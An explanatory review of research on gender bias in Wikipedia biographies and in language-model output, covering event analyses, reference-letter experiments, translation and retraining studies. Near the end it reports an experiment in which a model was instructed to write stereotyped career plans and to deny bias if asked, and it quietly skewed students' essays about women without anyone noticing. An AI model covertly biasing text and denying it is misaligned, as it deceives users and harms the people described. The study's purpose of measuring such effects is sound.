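In *Women in blue?* (2026), Bayer and Czarking0 report that women in the group were significantly less likely than men to have a biography until 2018, and that the trend reversed in 2022. Much of the change came from Women in Red, a volunteer project that writes missing biographies of women. Its affiliated editors created 78 of the 163 women's biographies added since 2015.

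Biology may be unusual. A second 2026 study that Bayer and Czarking0 review surveyed 1,839 professors in Germany. It found that in science and engineering, women were more likely than men to have a German Wikipedia article, with no difference in other fields. PsyPost's *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page* reports that earlier research on sociologists, economists and physicists had found men about twice as likely as women to have an article.

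Both 2026 studies measure who has an article, not how much the articles say about marriage or family. The comparisons of marriage and family words described above all use Wikipedia text from 2014 to 2020, before women biologists overtook men. New biographies could change those results even if editors changed none of the older articles. If many of the women added are scientists, and scientists' articles say little about their private lives, the share of women's biographies that mention a marriage would fall.

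## Peng's wider work and the link from Wikipedia to language models

Sun and Peng did not test language models, but they warned that someone could use their corpus to generate stereotyped text. Evidence on whether Wikipedia's patterns reach language models comes from Peng's other research and from later experiments by other groups.

### Wikipedia as training text

Wikipedia once made up a large part of language models' training text. BERT, an influential model from 2019, was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) rebuilt this training text at its original size, about 3 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

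Wikipedia probably makes up a much smaller share of training text now. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. BERT's entire training text, only part of which came from Wikipedia, was 3 billion tokens, which would be 0.02 percent of Llama 3's if used once. Wikipedia's influence could be greater than that, because it has grown, developers may train more than once on sources they trust, and many other websites copy or paraphrase its articles.

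Companies often disclose too little for anyone to work out the share. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) list English Wikipedia among the training data for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, but note that OpenAI describes the data only vaguely.

### Fairy tales: from single events to sequences

Peng worked on two later studies that applied the event method to fairy tales and extended it to sequences of events. Sun co-authored only the first.

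The first, *A Moral- and Event- Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2022), analysed 624 tales. One program found the characters and inferred each one's gender from the pronouns used for them. Another found the events in the sentences mentioning each character and put them in time order. A third kept an event only if the character took part in it. This last step links each event to a character who took part in it, which the trigger words in the Wikipedia study could not do.

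The events most strongly associated with female characters included "spin", "comb" and "bake", while those most strongly associated with male characters included "shoot", "hit" and "appoint". Zhou and colleagues also ranked broader types of event by how strongly they were associated with each gender. Marrying came second for women and being elected came fourth for men, much as in the title of the Wikipedia paper. But suing somebody came first for women, which is strange for fairy tales and suggests that some types were too rare to rank reliably or that the software mislabelled them.

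The event "marry" appeared 195 times for female characters and 223 times for male ones. The tales have 2,125 female and 4,405 male characters, so this is about 9 marriages per 100 female characters and 5 per 100 male ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that women are more closely associated with marriage. However, a fairy-tale wedding usually has one bride and one groom, so the two counts are bound to be similar. The rates differ mainly because the tales have about twice as many male characters.

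They also report that women weep and men kill before they marry, but neither "weep" nor "kill" is in their printed lists of the five most gendered events before marriage.

The second study, *Are Fairy Tales Fair?* (2023), has better statistics. Toro Isaza, Xu and colleagues analyzed 278 tales, distinguishing the character who performs an action from the one who receives it. They then drew 1,000 random samples of the tales, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the odds ratios each time to get 95 percent confidence intervals. Sun and Peng did not make this check, which also accounts for long stories that mention many weddings.

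Of 257 combinations of event type and role, 14 percent leaned significantly towards men and 11 percent towards women. Chance alone would produce about 5 percent in total. Women were 2.9 times as likely as men to be in the receiving role in intimate events such as marriage. Some results went against stereotype, with female characters 6.8 times as likely as male characters to defy authority and helping others leaning towards men.

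About a fifth of the pairs of successive events also differed by gender. For example, gaining or losing a possession was about equally common for both genders, but the events just before it differed. Three-quarters of these pairs occurred 11 times or fewer, so any single pair is weak evidence.

### Bias in software and in generated text

Peng has also studied whether language software works equally well for women and men, which is the reason the Wikipedia study included a calibration step. In *Man is to person as woman is to location*, Mehrabi, Gowda, Peng and colleagues (2020) used 139 years of US baby names to test programs that pick out names in text. The programs failed to recognise female names as people's names more often than male names. A researcher who used such a program to count the women in biographies would undercount them, and might wrongly attribute the shortfall to the biographies.

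Peng's work on language models began before the Wikipedia paper. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019), which she wrote with Sheng, Chang and others, measured bias in the text that models generated from chosen prompts. *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* (2020), by the same group, showed that changing a model's input could make its text more negative about one group of people and more positive about another, or even out the difference, so the same model could look more or less biased.

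In *Towards Robust NLG Evaluation with Syntactically-diverse Prompts*, Aggarwal, Sun and Peng (2022) changed the sentence structure of prompts that earlier researchers had used. The overall trends were similar, but some structures led to the opposite conclusion.

These experiments measured what models wrote without tracing it to the training text. *"Nice Try, Kiddo"* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2021) came closer to doing so. It studied ad hominems, which attack a person instead of the person's argument, in replies to Twitter posts written by people and by DialoGPT, a conversational model. Both sets of replies contained more of these attacks when the posts were about Black Lives Matter or MeToo than when they were about veganism or working from home.

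Sheng and colleagues also found that the frequency of personal attacks in the training data influenced how likely the model was to produce them. They recommend choosing training data carefully, and they reduced the attacks further by restricting the model's choice of words as it generated a reply. The finding about training data is direct evidence that training text can affect output. But a model might not pick up an uneven distribution of weddings across thousands of long biographies as easily, because it is much subtler than a personal attack in a short reply.

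### Reference letters from Wikipedia biographies

Sun and Peng returned to their Wikipedia data in 2023 to test language models. In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) asked models to write reference letters and looked especially at agency. Agentic language presents someone as leading, achieving or acting independently, while communal language presents someone as warm, helpful and cooperative.

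They began with 120 letters from ChatGPT about a woman called Kelly or a man called Joseph, varying only the age and occupation. Agentic words were more common in the letters about Joseph (odds ratio 1.18), while words about personal life were more common in those about Kelly (0.84).

For the main experiment, they took the biographies Sun and Peng had collected and swapped names and gendered words so that each had a female and a male version, for a total of 6,028. ChatGPT wrote a letter for each one, and Alpaca, an open model, produced 4,228 usable letters.

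ChatGPT's letters for men were significantly more agentic and more positive than its letters for women. Alpaca's letters for men were more agentic and more formal. With thousands of letters, even a small gap can be statistically significant, so these tests show that a gap exists but not how large it is.

Wan and colleagues then separated out sentences that the biography did not support. For both models, these invented sentences about women were significantly less agentic than the full letters.

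Wan and Chang (2024) later found in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* that the program for classifying sentences as agentic or communal was right only 66 percent of the time, which casts some doubt on the measurement. Random errors would tend to hide a gap between women and men, but errors that depended on gender could create one.

The women and men in this experiment had identical life stories, so the difference must have come from associations that the models already had. The models could have learned these from any part of their training, so the experiment doesn't show that the bias came from Wikipedia, even though the biographies did. Both models are now obsolete, and the results are mainly of historical interest.

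### The argument that models inherit Wikipedia's slant

Rettberg and Wigers argue that a language model trained on Wikipedia will generate text that is more gender-biased than the real world. A model learns which words and ideas tend to occur together. Citing Sun and Peng, they write that Wikipedia profiles of men focus on careers, while those of women focus more on families.

Their summary goes further than the original study, which compared events within sections and did not measure what whole articles focus on.

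Rettberg and Wigers generated 11,800 stories with gpt-4o-mini, 50 for each of 236 countries, to study plots and national stereotypes, so they did not test the claim about gender either. Romance was almost absent from the stories, although a great deal of human fiction is about it. That is hard to explain if models simply reproduce the patterns in their training text.

Speech translation allows a closer test because some models were trained on a single public dataset that researchers can inspect. The English sentence "I have become a student" doesn't reveal the speaker's gender, but in Italian the verb is "diventata" for a woman and "diventato" for a man. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) compares how often each form occurred in the training data with how often models chose it when translating into Spanish, French and Italian.

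On average, the masculine form accounted for about 70 percent of occurrences. A model that always picked the more common form of each word would have produced mostly masculine translations. The main model that Conti and colleagues studied chose a feminine form 501 times across the three languages, and in 443 of those cases the feminine was the rarer form in the training data.

The model's input included the speaker's voice, which weakens this as evidence against inheritance. Conti and colleagues therefore also tested the model without the audio. It then gave the masculine form an average probability of 0.74 to 0.81, depending on the language, exaggerating the imbalance in its training data. A second type of model gave the masculine form a probability of 0.63 to 0.64, slightly below that form's share of the training data.

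The main model also made more mistakes about women, using the correct gender for only 77 to 81 percent of feminine terms, compared with 91 to 94 percent of masculine ones.

The models had therefore learned that masculine forms are more common without copying the pattern for each word. If the same is true of biographies, a model might learn a general association between women and family without learning to put women's weddings in the Career section.

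### Changing what a model learns from

A stronger test is to change the training text, train the model again and see whether its bias changes. Doing this repeatedly with large models takes too much computing, so Trhlik and colleagues used BabyLMs, small models that learn from about 100 million words, including speech to children, books, subtitles and Wikipedia. Training one took about 30 hours of graphics-processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

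Words for men and boys made up 2.07 percent of this text, and words for women and girls 1.03 percent. To balance them, Trhlik and colleagues added a copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, with the gender reversed. This made the text about 59 percent longer, which could itself have affected the model, so they trained another model on text with the same number of randomly chosen sentences added instead.

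They measured bias with two standard tests that check whether a model gives a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than an alternative. During ordinary training, the bias score rose early and then levelled off. The balanced text clearly limited this rise, while the random copies reduced bias only slightly. The result held when they repeated the balanced training from four random starting points.

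Besides gender balance, toxic and hateful sentences also affected the bias score. Removing these sentences, which made up about 3.4 percent of the text, lowered the score significantly. Removing the same number of harmless sentences had a smaller effect.

These experiments show that training text can cause bias in a model, at least in a small one. The link to biographies is less direct. The two tests cover stereotypes besides gender, and they measure which sentence a model rates higher, not what it writes. Trhlik and colleagues note that scores on such tests have only a limited correlation with bias in practical tasks. Reversing the gender of every sentence is also a much larger change than moving some mentions of weddings from one section of an article to another.

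### Recent measurements and the effect of instructions

Wan and Chang asked ChatGPT, Mistral and Llama 3 to write biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters, and compared the results with text by people. They measured agency with a new classifier that was right 92 percent of the time. For each kind of text, the largest gap in agency between men and women was in text written by one of the models rather than people.

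The comparison is uneven. Wan and Chang could not find a public set of human reference letters, so they used the generated letters from 2023 instead. They also gave the models little information beyond details such as a name, gender, race and occupation. With so few facts, a model may rely on stereotypes more than a person describing someone real would.

They then added an instruction to avoid bias in agency, and report that such instructions often make bias worse. Their overall score, which combines gender, race and the two together, worsened for two of the three models. For gender alone, the average score roughly halved for ChatGPT (from 34.6 to 16.1) and Llama 3 (from 50.1 to 23.0), but rose for Mistral (from 52.0 to 70.5).

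In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) tested a later model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They wrote four short biographies of graduates, made a version of each with 100 male and 100 female names in turn, and asked the model to write a career plan for every version. Their agency score is the share of sentences in a plan that the classifier labels agentic. They also asked 123 students to write similar plans, some with help from the model.

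| Essays | Instructions to the model | Agency, men | Agency, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | Neutral | 0.610 | 0.591 |
| Written by the model | Biased | 0.631 | 0.288 |
| Written by students | No model used | 0.750 | 0.632 |
| Written by students with the model | Neutral | 0.676 | 0.644 |
| Written by students with the model | Biased | 0.723 | 0.481 |

The neutral instructions told the model not to be biased or suggest stereotypical jobs, so the small gap under them doesn't show that the model is unbiased by default. The biased instructions told it that men are naturally driven and women naturally warm, and that it should deny any bias if asked. Hossain and colleagues showed how far instructions can change the output, but did not measure what the model writes without either set of instructions.

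The model also showed stereotypes about work, even though its agency scores were equal. Under the neutral instructions, it recommended a job held mostly by men in 67.5 percent of essays about men and the same share of essays about women. It almost never recommended a job held mostly by women.

The biased model also made the students' essays about women less agentic, while their essays about men changed little. None of the 42 students who used it reported noticing anything unusual about its suggestions. Students who worked without a model also described men more agentically than women, but this result is less certain because there were only 20 essays about each gender.

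### Isolating Wikipedia's contribution

None of these experiments isolates Wikipedia's effect on a model. Trhlik and colleagues came closest in another part of their study, where they further trained three pretrained models, BERT and two BabyLMs, on 10 million words of Wikipedia. They had balanced this text by adding copies of sentences with the gender reversed. The bias scores of all three models fell.

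That result shows that balanced Wikipedia text can reduce a model's bias, but it does not show that ordinary Wikipedia text increases it. Researchers could test whether it does by training two models on text that differs only in its Wikipedia biographies. One model would learn from the biographies as they stand, and the other from a version in which marriages appear equally often in women's and men's Career sections. The researchers could then have both models write new biographies and count the events in each section, as Sun and Peng did with Wikipedia's.
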